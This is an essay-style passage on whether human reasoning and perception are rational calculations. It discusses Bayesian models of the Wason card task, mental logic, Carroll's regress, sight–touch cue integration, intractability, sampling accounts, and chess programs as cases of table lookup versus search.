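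People's choices also depend on the consequences of a mistake. In Kirby's fourth experiment, participants imagined enforcing a drinking-age rule in a bar, where the not-q cards represented underage customers. When one of these was a four-year-old, 71% checked what the child was drinking. The figure fell to 39% when participants could be fired for offending an innocent customer, and rose to 80% when they could be fired for missing a guilty one. Oaksford and Chater model these choices with expected utility, since an enforcer already knows the rule and wants to catch offenders. People adjusted to instructions they had only just read, so a fixed habit of turning certain cards cannot explain their behaviour.

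### Can rational accounts fit anything?

When people fail by the standard of logic, a theorist can look for another standard that they meet, which again raises the suspicion that rational analysis can fit any behaviour. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that Bayesian models have so many adjustable assumptions about beliefs and goals that they can make almost any behaviour look optimal, and compared them to just-so stories. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had complained a year earlier that such models were rarely constrained by measurements of the environment or evidence about mental processes.

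Chater and Oaksford again answer that rational explanations should meet the ordinary standards of science, such as simplicity and independent plausibility. Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, adds a distinction between vague and flexible models. A vague model makes no definite predictions, while a flexible one makes definite predictions that change with its parameter values. She argues that Bayesian models are at worst flexible, and that some have no free parameters because the experiment fixes the probabilities. She also credits Oaksford and Chater's model with bringing detailed quantitative predictions to a field where researchers had mostly collected qualitative effects.

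By these standards, the card model is simple. Its three parameters are the prior probability of independence and the frequencies of p and q. Changing the prior hardly affects the order of the cards, so the explanation depends mainly on the two frequencies.

Some independent evidence supports the rarity assumption. When Anderson fitted a Bayesian model to separate data on how people judge causes, he estimated a probability of about 0.25 for a cause and 0.27 for an effect. But people who expect causes and effects to be rare might not expect the same of letters and numbers.

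Exact percentages depend heavily on values that nobody measured. The 2003 version converts each card's share of the total expected gain into a probability of choosing it:

P(card chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.37 − 9.06 × share))

In the worked example, the formula predicts that 99% of people will turn the p card, 32% the q card, 14% the not-q card and 10% the not-p card. Lowering the frequency of q from 20% to 15% raises the prediction for the q card to 50%, much closer to the observed 62%. A theorist who can choose the frequency after seeing the results can improve the fit, although the predicted order of the cards stays the same.

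Oaksford and Chater sometimes made this kind of choice. Kirby told participants in his second experiment that the computer made errors 10% of the time. Oaksford and Chater set the probability of independence to 1%, arguing that people would find 10% unreasonably high for a computer. They may be right, but they replaced the experimenter's number with one they found more plausible.

A much simpler theory explains some of the same results. Jonathan Evans found that people tend to choose the cards named in the rule, even when the rule contains a "not", and he called this matching bias. Given the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 2 on the other", they still tend to turn the A and the 2, which is now the logically correct choice. Oaksford and Chater explain this by rarity. Far more cards lack a 2 than have one, so the second half of the rule no longer describes something rare.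 They assigned a different range of probabilities to each arrangement of negatives, and the model's values for the cards then correlated at 0.92 with the number of people who chose them. They also cite experiments in which matching disappeared when the rule had realistic content, which a habit of matching alone would not explain.

Other critics objected to the norm itself. Evans and David Over pointed out that a person who goes from 75% confident to 25% confident has learned something, although her uncertainty is 0.81 bits both before and after. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis of the task agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered both in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). They replied to Evans and Over that an equivalent measure avoids the problem. One such measure tracks how far beliefs move instead of how much uncertainty remains. It gives exactly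 the same expected gains when averaged over the possible outcomes. They rejected Laming's analysis and defended their own assumptions.

The disagreement with Laming depends partly on what the rule is about. If it covers only the four cards on the table, the 2 can't break it, and turning the A and the 7 is enough to find out whether it is true. In Oaksford and Chater's model, the cards are a sample used to learn about a more general rule, as ravens are. People may well understand the task in this way, since most rules they meet are general. If so, their choices are rational only as answers to a question about the general rule, which is not the question in the instructions.

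The model is more than a just-so story, because it explains several patterns with few parameters and correctly predicts that people will turn the not-q card more often when p is common. Its support is weakest in experiments that control the probabilities directly, which should provide the most convincing evidence. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises sixteen competing theories of the task, based on meanings, logical rules, heuristics, probabilities and other ideas. Evans (2009), in *Does rational analysis stand up to rational analysis?*, agrees with Oaksford and Chater that people resemble Bayesians much more than logicians, but thinks they overstate how rational people are in everyday life.

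None of this requires people to calculate expected gains. Oaksford and Chater suggest that the more flexibly people respond to relevant details, the stronger the case that they are calculating. Kirby's results give that case some support, but people might instead have switched between a few simple strategies, such as "look for offenders" and "leave customers alone".

### Testing whether people follow logical rules

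The theory of mental logic claims that people reason by calculation. According to its main proponents, the psychologists Martin Braine and Lance Rips, people apply rules of proof to mental representations of sentences. *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (Oaksford and Chater, 2009) compares these systems of proof to those in theorem-proving computer programs.

One such rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". Another lets us infer "q" from "p or q" and "not p". Suppose someone knows that Ann is in Paris or Rome, that she isn't in Paris, and that if she is in Rome, she is with Bob. It follows by the second rule that Ann is in Rome, and then by modus ponens that she is with Bob. Since the theory specifies the steps, it predicts which arguments people will find difficult as well as which they will accept.

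Rips tested this with error rates. His model gives each rule a probability of being available when a person needs it. If the two rules above are available 90% and 80% of the time, independently of each other, a person will complete the proof about Ann 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. The model also allows for guessing. In a study published in 1983, Rips asked people to judge a range of arguments and estimated the availability of each rule from their answers. The model fitted their error rates well, but because he estimated the probabilities from the same answers, this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for new arguments would have been.

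Response times provide a second test. If people carry out the steps one after another, an argument that needs an extra step should take longer, even if it has no more words. Researchers have to allow for length, because longer arguments take longer to read and are harder to remember. In 1984, Braine and colleagues assigned a difficulty to each rule and added up the difficulties of the steps in each problem. The totals predicted how hard people found the problems, and length alone could not explain the result.

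Modus tollens, which leads from "if p, then q" and "not q" to "not p", is a good test case. It is valid, like modus ponens, and about as short. But Braine and Rips do not count it among the basic rules, so in their theory a person has to reach the conclusion indirectly. She supposes p, derives q by modus ponens, notices that this contradicts "not q", and rejects the supposition. The theory therefore predicts more errors and slower answers than for modus ponens. Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens, while a substantial minority fail to draw modus tollens, and those who draw it tend to take longer.

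These results count against the view that the mind simply recognises valid arguments, but they don't establish that people use rules of proof. Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne explain similar results by mental models, in which people imagine the situations that would make the premises true and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them. On this theory, people make more errors and take longer when they have more situations to imagine. Both theories predict that people will find modus tollens harder than modus ponens, so researchers can only decide between them with arguments that require many rule applications but few situations, or the reverse.

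Byrne reported a more direct challenge in 1989. She told people that if Mary has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that Mary has an essay to write. From this, 96% concluded that Mary would study late. When Byrne added that Mary will study late in the library if it stays open, only 38% drew that conclusion. In standard logic, adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid, so a person who automatically applied modus ponens to the first two sentences would still have drawn the conclusion.

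Chater and Oaksford make the same point about an example that Rips uses to introduce his theory. Its premises are that if Calvin deposits 50 cents, he'll get a Coke, and that Calvin deposits 50 cents. People know that he won't get a Coke if the machine is broken or empty, so they may treat the conclusion as only probable. Guy Politzer and Braine replied to Byrne that her extra sentence makes people doubt the original rule. Someone who no longer believes a premise has no reason to draw the conclusion, even if they reason by modus ponens whenever they accept the premises. This defence is reasonable, but it means that much of the explanation for people's inferences depends on how they decide which premises to believe.

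Wason's task doesn't refute mental logic either. Rips regards choosing cards as a looser kind of problem than drawing a conclusion from premises, and Oaksford and Chater agree that, on that view, the results don't count against his theory. They also warn against inferring much from poor performance on verbal puzzles. A person's retina may carry out elaborate mathematical operations on an image, but the person can't use it to do mathematics homework. Similarly, a mind could calculate with logic or probability and still be unable to apply that ability to a puzzle about cards.

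### Lewis Carroll's regress

If mental logic is right, people not only conform to modus ponens but use it. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895, in a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, why using a rule can't mean consulting it at every step.

The tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z plainly follows, but says he doesn't yet accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. Each addition lengthens the tortoise's list of premises without getting him to accept Z.

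Achilles's mistake is to treat the rule as another premise, when the tortoise needs to reason from the premises he already has. The same problem arises for a mind that has to consult a rule before every inference. It looks up modus ponens and reads that from "if p, then q" and "p" one may infer "q". It then has to work out that the present case fits this description and that it may therefore infer the conclusion. That is itself an inference, so the mind has to consult a rule again, and the process never ends.

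At some point, then, a reasoner must go from premises to conclusion without looking anything up. Rips's theory can meet this requirement, because he implemented it as a computer program. The program may search a list of rules for one that fits, but the machinery that finds and carries out the rule runs without looking up further rules. A defender of mental logic can say that the brain works the same way.

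This makes it harder to separate rule-following from behaviour that a rule merely describes. If a built-in transition counts as using modus ponens, perhaps a thermostat uses it too, since it "accepts" that if the room is cold the heating should be on, detects that the room is cold, and turns on the heating. One difference is that a thermostat handles a single conditional, while someone who uses modus ponens can apply it to unfamiliar conditionals on any subject and use the result in a further step. Braine and Rips look for evidence of this kind of organisation when they predict errors and times from the number and type of steps. Rational calculation requires a process with the right organisation, and Carroll's argument gives no reason to think that the process must also consult a statement of the rule.

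### Seeing that the premises support the conclusion

Some philosophers think that inference requires more than a well-organised process. In *What is inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian proposed that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. He calls this the taking condition. It is meant to apply to reasoning a person does herself, however quickly, and not to brain processes she knows nothing about.

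The condition is supposed to distinguish inference from association. Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first, because he doesn't regard the fact that he is having fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering.

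A main objection to the taking condition is that it seems to restart Carroll's regress. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do. The tortoise already believes this when he accepts C, and it doesn't get him to Z. To get there, he apparently has to reason from this belief to the conclusion, and by the taking condition that requires a further belief about support. Replacing the belief with an intuition doesn't obviously help, because the intuition would still have to produce the conclusion somehow.

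Boghossian responds to this problem by suggesting that a person takes her premises to support her conclusion by following a rule of inference. Following a rule cannot consist in inferring what the rule requires, because the regress would return, and he doubts that it is just a disposition to behave as the rule requires. He is willing to treat rule-following as something that nobody can explain in simpler terms. This stops the regress, but a psychologist then cannot tell from a description of the mechanism whether a system follows a rule. An alternative is to weaken the condition, so that a person takes her premises to support her conclusion if, for example, she would give up the conclusion on losing confidence in them. The depressed man fails this condition, because he would still believe in suffering if he found that he wasn't enjoying himself. Young children can also satisfy the weaker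 condition more easily, since they seem to draw inferences before they have any concept of support.

Asking people for their reasons doesn't settle whether they meet Boghossian's original condition. In 1975 Wason and Evans asked participants to explain their choices. When the rule contained a "not", people tended to choose the two cards it named, which was correct, and explained that they were trying to prove the rule false. When the rule had no "not", the same people tended to choose the named cards again, which was now incorrect, and explained that they were trying to prove the rule true. Wason and Evans suspected that people had made up the reasons to suit choices that had another cause. If so, even those who chose correctly and gave a sound logical justification did not choose the cards because of it, so they did not meet Boghossian's condition.

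## Combining sight and touch

Someone who picks up a matchbox and looks at it judges its height in a moment, without being aware of working anything out. She can't give reasons for her judgement, whereas people in Wason's card task could, even if they made the reasons up afterwards. Yet experiments on judgements like this have produced some of the closest matches between human behaviour and probability theory, and have persuaded some researchers that the brain calculates with probabilities.

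### Weighting each sense by its reliability

The person with the matchbox has two estimates of its height, one from her eyes and one from her fingers, and neither is exact. Ernst (2006) lists two advantages of having both. One sense can take over if the other is unavailable or its information gets worse, and combining the two estimates can be more reliable than using either alone.

The best way to combine the estimates depends on how much each one varies. Its standard deviation, σ, is roughly the typical size of its error, and its variance is σ². Its reliability is the inverse of the variance, 1/σ². Suppose that the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, and that the person has no prior reason to expect one height more than another. The most probable height under Bayes' rule is then a weighted average, in which each sense's weight is its share of the total reliability:

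best estimate = w_sight × seen height + w_touch × felt height

w_sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch), and w_touch = 1 − w_sight

combined variance = (σ²_sight × σ²_touch) / (σ²_sight + σ²_touch)

For example, suppose sight has a standard deviation of 1 mm and touch has one of 2 mm. Their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. If the box looks 56 mm tall and feels 51 mm tall, the best estimate is 55 mm. This estimate has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm, smaller than that of either sense. A plain average would have a standard deviation of about 1.12 mm, which is worse than the 1 mm from using sight alone.

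Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine the senses in this way. Four observers looked into a mirror that reflected a three-dimensional computer image of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall. They reached beneath the mirror, which hid their hand, and gripped the bar between finger and thumb. Two motorised devices simulated the bar by pushing back against their fingertips, so the researchers could make it look one height and feel another. The researchers could also make sight less reliable by randomly moving the dots in the image nearer or farther away.

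The observers compared the heights of bars that they could only see or only feel, which showed how reliable each sense was. By touch, they needed a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height to pick the taller bar 84% of the time. By sight, they needed 4% when the image was clear and 20% when it was noisiest. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so the rule predicts the weight for sight without any adjustable parameters. The predicted weight is 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²), or about 0.82, with the clear image and about 0.15 with the noisiest one.

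The observers also judged bars that they could see and feel at the same time. They examined two bars in turn, for one second each, and chose the taller. The seen and felt heights of one bar were the same, while those of the other differed by up to 6 mm. If a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems equal in height to a bar that both looks and feels 57 mm tall, the observer is giving sight a weight of (57 − 52) / (58 − 52), or 0.83.

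The weights Ernst and Banks measured were close to the predictions. Sight dominated when the image was clear, and touch dominated when the image was noisiest. Since the noise varied at random from trial to trial, the observers must have adjusted their weights within the one second they had with each bar. They received no feedback, and none noticed that the seen and felt heights sometimes differed.

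An observer could produce roughly the right average by relying on sight in 80% of trials and on touch in the rest. But in the matchbox example, her judgements would then have a variance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice the optimum. Ernst and Banks found that their observers distinguished heights about as finely as the rule predicts, which counts against this kind of switching. Precision is less useful for telling similar weights apart, because giving sight a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8 raises the standard deviation only from 0.89 to 0.92. The case for this exact rule therefore depends mostly on the measured weights.

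### Where people depart from the rule

Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the finding from size to shape. But the rule assumes both estimates concern the same object, which isn't always true. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that precision was nearly optimal when the seen and felt surfaces were in the same place and worse when they were apart. Ernst and Banks never made the seen and felt heights differ by more than 11%, and they expected that observers might disregard one sense if the conflict were larger.

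However, people do not simply switch from combining to ignoring. *Resolving multisensory conflict* describes an experiment in which people judged the rates of sounds and visual signals. In most conditions, they neither merged the two rates into one nor judged each independently of the other.

A more elaborate Bayesian model can explain this. Konrad Körding and colleagues proposed that people also estimate how likely it is that two signals have a common cause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a voice and a moving mouth have a common cause. If the two are far apart, at a distance that occurs 2% of the time with a common cause and 10% of the time without one, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 17%. What she sees should then have only a small influence on where she hears the voice. If the two are close together, at a distance that occurs 30% of the time with a common cause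 and 10% of the time without one, the probability rises to 75%, and she should combine the signals much more.

*Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* reports a 2025 experiment in which models of this type predicted where people located sounds and images much better than models that always combine the senses. The best model explained 94% of the variance in people's responses, but it had separate parameters for different conditions, so this is weaker evidence than Ernst and Banks's predictions, which they derived from separate measurements. According to *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration*, a person's prior probability of a common cause stays stable over time within a given task, which suggests that it is more than a number chosen to improve the fit.

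A good fit is also more convincing if simpler models fit worse. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* notes that earlier studies reporting optimal integration of emotional cues did not compare the Bayesian model with a competing model. It adds a competing model that gives equal weight to a person's face and body and to the background scene.

The size-weight illusion is a harder case for Bayesian models. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger things usually weigh more, so combining this expectation with the evidence from the hand should make the larger one feel heavier, if either does. Megan Peters and colleagues offered a Bayesian explanation in 2016. But in a version that Isabel Won and colleagues reported in 2019, people lifted a 250-gram box alone and then with two 30-gram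 boxes, and said the single box felt heavier than all three together. It is hard to see how any consistent set of beliefs about weight could lead to that conclusion.

### Combining the senses without calculating variances

Ernst and Banks describe how the brain could weight sight and touch by their reliability without calculating the variance of either. Many neurons respond most strongly to one preferred height and less strongly to heights near it. In their proposal, one group of these neurons receives input from the eyes and another from the hand, and the brain multiplies the responses of each pair of neurons with the same preferred height. The largest product would determine the perceived height.

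Here is an invented example in which the bar looks 57 mm tall and feels 54 mm tall:

| Preferred height (mm) | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch neurons | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Sight neurons, clear image | 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Product | 0 | 9 | 42 | 40 | 12 |
| Sight neurons, noisy image | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Product | 60 | 72 | 63 | 40 | 18 |

With a clear image, the products peak at 56 mm, close to the seen height. A noisy image spreads the sight neurons' responses more widely, and the peak moves to 55 mm, closer to the felt height. The network changes how much each sense counts without measuring any variance or storing any weight.

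This shows that people could adjust their weights within a second without calculating them. But it isn't clearly a case of description without calculation, because Bayes' rule also involves multiplying. The network carries out Bayes' rule with a flat prior if each neuron's response stands for how probable the evidence would be at its preferred height, but only produces the same results as the rule if the responses are just signals that happen to combine well. To tell which is true, a researcher would have to find out how the rest of the brain uses the responses, because the arithmetic is the same either way.

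### The transfer test

In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue that perception must be near-optimal if it is Bayesian inference, but that near-optimal performance is only weak evidence that it is. They describe a process that combines cues almost optimally although it hardly resembles Bayesian decision theory. A learner could find the best response to each situation by trial and error and store the results in a table. With enough practice, its responses would match those of a system that calculated them.

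Bayesian decision theory derives the best response from how common each state of the world is (the prior), how reliable the evidence is, and what each outcome is worth. A system that learns these separately can combine them in new ways. With five priors, five levels of reliability and five sets of payoffs, for example, it has to learn fifteen things and can then calculate how to respond to all 125 combinations. A system that looks up its responses in a table has to learn each combination by practice.

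Maloney and Mamassian therefore propose a transfer test. People learn a prior in one task and either the reliability of a cue or a set of payoffs in another, then do a task that combines the two for the first time. Someone who calculates should respond well immediately, while someone who uses a lookup table should respond badly at first and improve with feedback.

In *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, Maloney and Zhang (2010) review several relevant studies. In a 2008 experiment by Todd Hudson and colleagues, people first practised reaching for a target in a specified time, which let them learn how much their timing varied. They then earned 5 points for arriving within one time window and lost 15 for arriving within another. The best policy is to aim away from the penalty window by an amount that depends on how much one's timing varies. People came close to this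 optimum, with no obvious sign of learning during the main experiment. Hudson and colleagues also simulated a learner that adjusted its timing after each penalty or miss. Its average times were similar to people's, but its timing varied more and its successive reaches were more alike.

Mice do well on a related problem. In an experiment that Fuat Balci and colleagues published in 2009, food arrived either at one hopper after 3 seconds or at another after 6. A mouse that left the first hopper too early missed the early food, and one that left too late missed the late food. The best time to leave depends on how common each type of trial is and how accurately the mouse judges time. Mice were off by an average of 0.44 seconds, and people on a similar task with shorter delays were off by 0.17. Neither group improved noticeably during the experiment. Maloney and Zhang count this result as a success,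 and it suggests that passing the test doesn't require language or explicit reasoning.

But people fail on a task that looks only slightly harder. When they had to touch two targets in sequence within a time limit, they gave slightly more time to the first even when the second was worth five times as much.

These studies changed the payoffs or the frequencies of events, while Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Körding tested a new combination of prior and evidence in 2014. Participants first learned where a target tended to appear, with both precise and imprecise cues. After 400 trials, the spread of the target's positions changed, and for the next 200 trials participants saw the new spread with only one of the two kinds of cue. When the other cue returned, without feedback, they immediately gave it a different weight from before. They had never practised this combination, so they couldn't have looked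 up the new weight in a table.

Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) used a more complicated task in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, asking participants to guess where an octopus was hiding on a screen. White octopuses appeared around one place and black ones around another, and one colour was more spread out. Eight dots scattered around each octopus gave a further clue to its position. After three blocks of trials, the researchers introduced dots twice as widely scattered as any before.

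The rule for sight and touch gives the weight that participants should have put on these dots. The average of eight dots has an eighth of the variance of a single dot. For the colour of octopus whose position varied less, the standard deviation of that position was 1% of the screen's width. The standard deviation was 3% for the familiar dots and 6% for the new ones, so the variances of their averages were 9/8 (1.125) and 36/8 (4.5). The ideal weight on the dots therefore falls from 1/(1 + 1.125), or 0.47, for the familiar dots to 1/(1 + 4.5), or 0.18, for the new ones.

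In the first experiment, 26 participants did not give the new dots significantly less weight than the familiar ones, so they failed the test. In the second, the researchers told participants that one colour of octopus was more spread out than the other. These participants relied less on the new dots, but still far more than they should have. A third experiment included all the dots from the start, and the weights were still far from ideal. Participants therefore had trouble partly with learning such a complicated environment, not only with transferring what they had learned.

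Telling people about a task doesn't always help. Xue (2024) tested the theory that confidence reflects the probability of being right. People who knew how difficult a perceptual task would be hardly changed the amount of evidence they needed to report a given level of confidence.

A failed test doesn't rule out calculation, because an observer may carry out the right calculation with wrong estimates of the prior, the reliability of the evidence or the payoffs. Maloney and Zhang call such observers "imperfectly optimal". To keep this possibility from excusing every failure, they propose a comparison test, in which researchers infer a person's prior about the same thing from two different experiments. If the two priors differ, they write, there are serious grounds to question the whole Bayesian approach. Passing the transfer test shows that people store separate pieces of information and combine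 them appropriately, but they might store something simpler than a probability distribution, such as a typical position and a rough sense of how much things vary around it.

### Do Bayesian models describe mental processes?

In 2012, the philosopher Matteo Colombo and the neuroscientist Peggy Seriès argued for instrumentalism about Bayesian models of perception, the view that researchers should treat the models as tools for predicting and organising data. Their main argument is that the models fit behaviour without identifying the parts of the brain that produce it or what those parts do. Many mechanisms could weight sight and touch by their reliability, as Ernst and Banks's own suggestion illustrates. Colombo and Seriès thought the evidence at the time supported instrumentalism, but that this could change if Bayesian models began to predict features of neural mechanisms as well as behaviour.

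The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends realism, the view that successful Bayesian models are approximately true descriptions of mental processes. Scientists usually treat a theory's explanatory success as a reason to believe in what it describes, and he sees no reason to exempt psychology. His best evidence is that priors can change. People normally assume that light comes from above, which affects whether a shaded patch looks like a bump or a dent. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch surfaces whose shapes implied that the light was coming from a different direction. The participants' assumption about the light shifted, which also affected their judgements in a different visual task.

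A realist can easily explain this. The participants had a single assumption about the direction of light, touch changed it, and they used it in both tasks. An instrumentalist can put the same new prior into both models but can't explain why it should be the same. The argument is strong where such transfer occurs, and it requires only that some internal state function as a prior, not that the brain store explicit numbers.

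Later critics have questioned whether that state has to be a probability. Ned Block pointed out in 2018 that an object moving vertically doesn't look even slightly as if it is moving horizontally, although neurons that prefer horizontal motion respond to it a little. He argued that the best Bayesian account of perception does not need representations of probability. In 2021, Colombo, Lee Elkin and Stephan Hartmann added that Bayesian models are neither simpler nor more unifying than other theories of how the mind handles uncertainty, so their success gives no special reason for realism.

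In *Statistical Decision Theory and Biological Vision*, Maloney describes Bayesian decision theory as a proposed language for building models. Judging whether a language is useful is very different from testing a hypothesis about how vision works, so realism has to be tested on particular models that make new predictions.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, devised a test of this kind. It uses the fact that different combinations of prior and payoff can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose a person has to say whether a faint light is on the left or the right. In one version of the task, the light is on the left 80% of the time and both correct answers earn the same reward. In the other, the light appears equally often on each side, but a correct "left" earns four times as much as a correct "right". Both versions favour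 "left" by four to one, so the person should give the same answers in each.

If the experimenter secretly switches from the first version to the second, someone with a table of responses carries on as before and remains optimal, but someone who tracks frequencies and rewards separately has to learn both again. If she notices the new rewards first, she will favour "left" by sixteen to one until she also learns the new frequencies. A temporary decline in performance is therefore evidence that a person calculates.

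Sohn and Jazayeri applied this test to two tasks that researchers had already explained with Bayesian models. They found evidence for separately learned priors and payoffs when people reproduced time intervals, but not when people adapted to a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. So a realist interpretation may be right for one task and wrong for another, even if a Bayesian model fits both.

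### When exact calculation takes too long

For sight and touch, Bayes' rule requires only a few multiplications and a division, and a third sense would add one more term. The calculations become much harder when many unknowns affect each other. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) point to marginalisation, the step in which a Bayesian adds up probabilities over all the possible values of the things she isn't interested in. To tell whether a dark patch is a hole, she must consider every combination of lighting, surface colour, shadow and so on that could have produced it.

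With 10 yes-or-no unknowns there are 1,024 combinations, and with 30 there are about a billion. With 100, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in networks of causes and effects is NP-hard, so no known method can handle every such network in a practical amount of time as the networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Storage is a problem too. Maloney estimated the number of possible states of the world in a simple task of judging shape from shading, and concluded that nobody could plausibly learn or store a prior over all of them.

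Chater and colleagues hold that these difficulties do not affect as-if explanations. But in a 2018 paper, Iris van Rooij, Cory Wright, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham considered five readings of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the problem. Someone who behaves as if she calculated the most probable interpretation of every scene must somehow produce that interpretation every time. If no process can do this in a feasible amount of time, neither a heuristic nor a network of neurons can, and the as-if claim is false.

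A person meets new scenes all day and has a fraction of a second for each, so the comparison with a bird's wing does not help here. Chater and colleagues concede that flexible behaviour needs calculation on the spot. The argument of van Rooij and her colleagues makes that concession more serious, because an as-if explanation most needs a feasible process behind it when behaviour is most flexible.

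Defenders of rational description can reply that they claim only an approximate match. But Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation does not by itself make an intractable problem tractable. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby had proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard in general.

A puzzle shows why a rough estimate of a probability can be no easier to get than the exact value. The puzzle has 100 switches and a list of rules about which may be on together, and exactly one setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Given that every rule holds, the probability that the first switch is on is either 0 or 1, so any estimate that is off by less than 0.5 shows which. Someone who could quickly make such estimates could solve the whole puzzle by making one for each switch, and nobody knows a method that quickly solves all puzzles like this.

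Perception probably doesn't involve puzzles this contrived. Van Rooij and her colleagues accept that the problems people face may have features that make them manageable, but they want theorists to say what those features are. Suppose, for example, that 100 yes-or-no unknowns form a chain in which each directly affects only the next. Working along the chain, combining the two possibilities at one link with the two at the next, takes about 400 multiplications. A theorist who claims that people perform near-optimally on such problems makes a claim about the environment that others can check. This claim is narrower than saying that people reason optimally in general, but a real process could make it true.

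### Drawing samples

One feasible process might be sampling, in which the brain generates possible states of the world one at a time instead of calculating how probable each one is. In 2016 Adam Sanborn and Chater called this idea "Bayesian brains without probabilities".

The rabbit that hears a rustle can illustrate a common sampling method. After the rustle, the probabilities of fox and no fox are in the ratio of 8 to 18. The sampler starts with one hypothesis and repeatedly considers switching to the other. It always switches to a more probable hypothesis, so it always moves from fox to no fox. It switches to a less probable one with a probability equal to that hypothesis's probability divided by the current one's, so it moves from no fox to fox 8 times in 18. In the long run it spends 31% of its time on fox, which is the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gives.

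The sampler compares only two hypotheses at a time, so it never needs the total in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which takes a long time to calculate when there are many hypotheses. With 100 unknowns, it could change one at a time and compare the new state with the old. But it may take a very long time to get from one good hypothesis to another when many bad ones separate them. In 2012 Samuel Gershman and colleagues suggested that this could explain why an ambiguous drawing of a cube seems to stay in one orientation for a while and then flip to the other.

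Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020 that people who can take only a few samples adjust for this by moving their estimates towards the middle. If a person draws n samples of an event whose probability is p, her average estimate is

(n × p + β) / (n + 2β)

where β measures the strength of the adjustment. With four samples and β = 1, she will on average judge a 10% chance to be 23% and a 90% chance to be 77%. Overestimating small probabilities and underestimating large ones is a familiar pattern in experiments. The adjustment is itself a piece of Bayesian reasoning, so in this theory people's judgements violate the laws of probability because of a process that the laws justify.

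A brain that works in this way carries out rational calculation, although it may never represent a probability as a number. The argument about intractability still applies to sampling. In the puzzle with 100 switches, a sampler has no quick way to find the one setting that obeys every rule, so theorists have to say which problems people can solve by sampling and specify which sampling method they use. Hahn describes John Anderson's Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories, which needs an approximation because even a small set of objects can be grouped in a huge number of ways. Sanborn and colleagues found that different approximations made the model predict different groupings. The optimal solution was the same in each case, so any difference in how well the approximations fit people's behaviour is evidence about the process people use rather than the norm.

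## Playing chess from a table, by search and by network

Researchers who study how people combine sight and touch have to infer the process mostly from people's judgements. Chess programs are easier to investigate, because researchers can read a program's code, or change the activity inside a network and see how its play changes. Chess also has a clear norm. If both sides play perfectly, every position is a win for one of them or a draw, and a perfect player never makes a move that worsens their result.

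Suppose White has a king on f6 and a rook on a7, Black has only a king on h8, and White is to move. The letters a to h count the columns from White's left, and the numbers count the rows from White's side. White has 21 legal moves. The best is to move the king to g6. Black's only legal reply is to move the king to g8, and the rook then gives checkmate on a8. Two of White's other moves lead to a draw. If the rook goes to h7, Black's king captures it, leaving only the two kings. If the rook goes to g7, Black has no legal move but isn't in check, so the game ends in stalemate. The remaining 18 moves still win, but more slowly.

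### Three programs, one move

An endgame table stores the result of perfect play for every position with a few pieces. A computer builds it by working backwards from the end of the game:

1. It lists every way of placing the three pieces, with either side to move. There are fewer than 2 × 64 × 63 × 62, or about 500,000.
2. It marks every position that is checkmate for Black.
3. It marks a position "White wins in one" if White can move to a checkmate.
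4. It marks a position "Black loses in one" if every legal move by Black leads to a position where White wins in one.
5. It marks a position "White wins in two" if White can move to one where Black loses in one, and carries on in this way until there is nothing left to mark. The other positions are draws.

In the example, step 2 marks the final position, with the rook on a8. Step 3 marks the position before it, and step 4 marks the one before that, where Black has only one legal move. Step 5 then marks the starting position as a win in two. During a game, the program looks up the positions that its 21 moves lead to and picks the move that wins fastest. Tables like this exist for endings with up to seven pieces. A game starts with 32, and each added piece multiplies the number of arrangements by roughly 60.

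A search engine works forwards from the position on the board. It tries each move, each reply and each answer to the reply, and scores the positions where it stops. Then it passes the scores back:

- value of a position on White's turn = the highest value White can move to
- value of a position on Black's turn = the lowest value Black can move to

Suppose the engine scores checkmate as 100, a draw as 0 and an extra rook as 5, and looks three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. King to g6 is worth 100, because Black's only reply allows mate. Both drawing moves are worth 0, and the rest are worth 5. If the engine stopped after White's first move, rook to h7 would score 5 instead of 0, because White would still have the rook.

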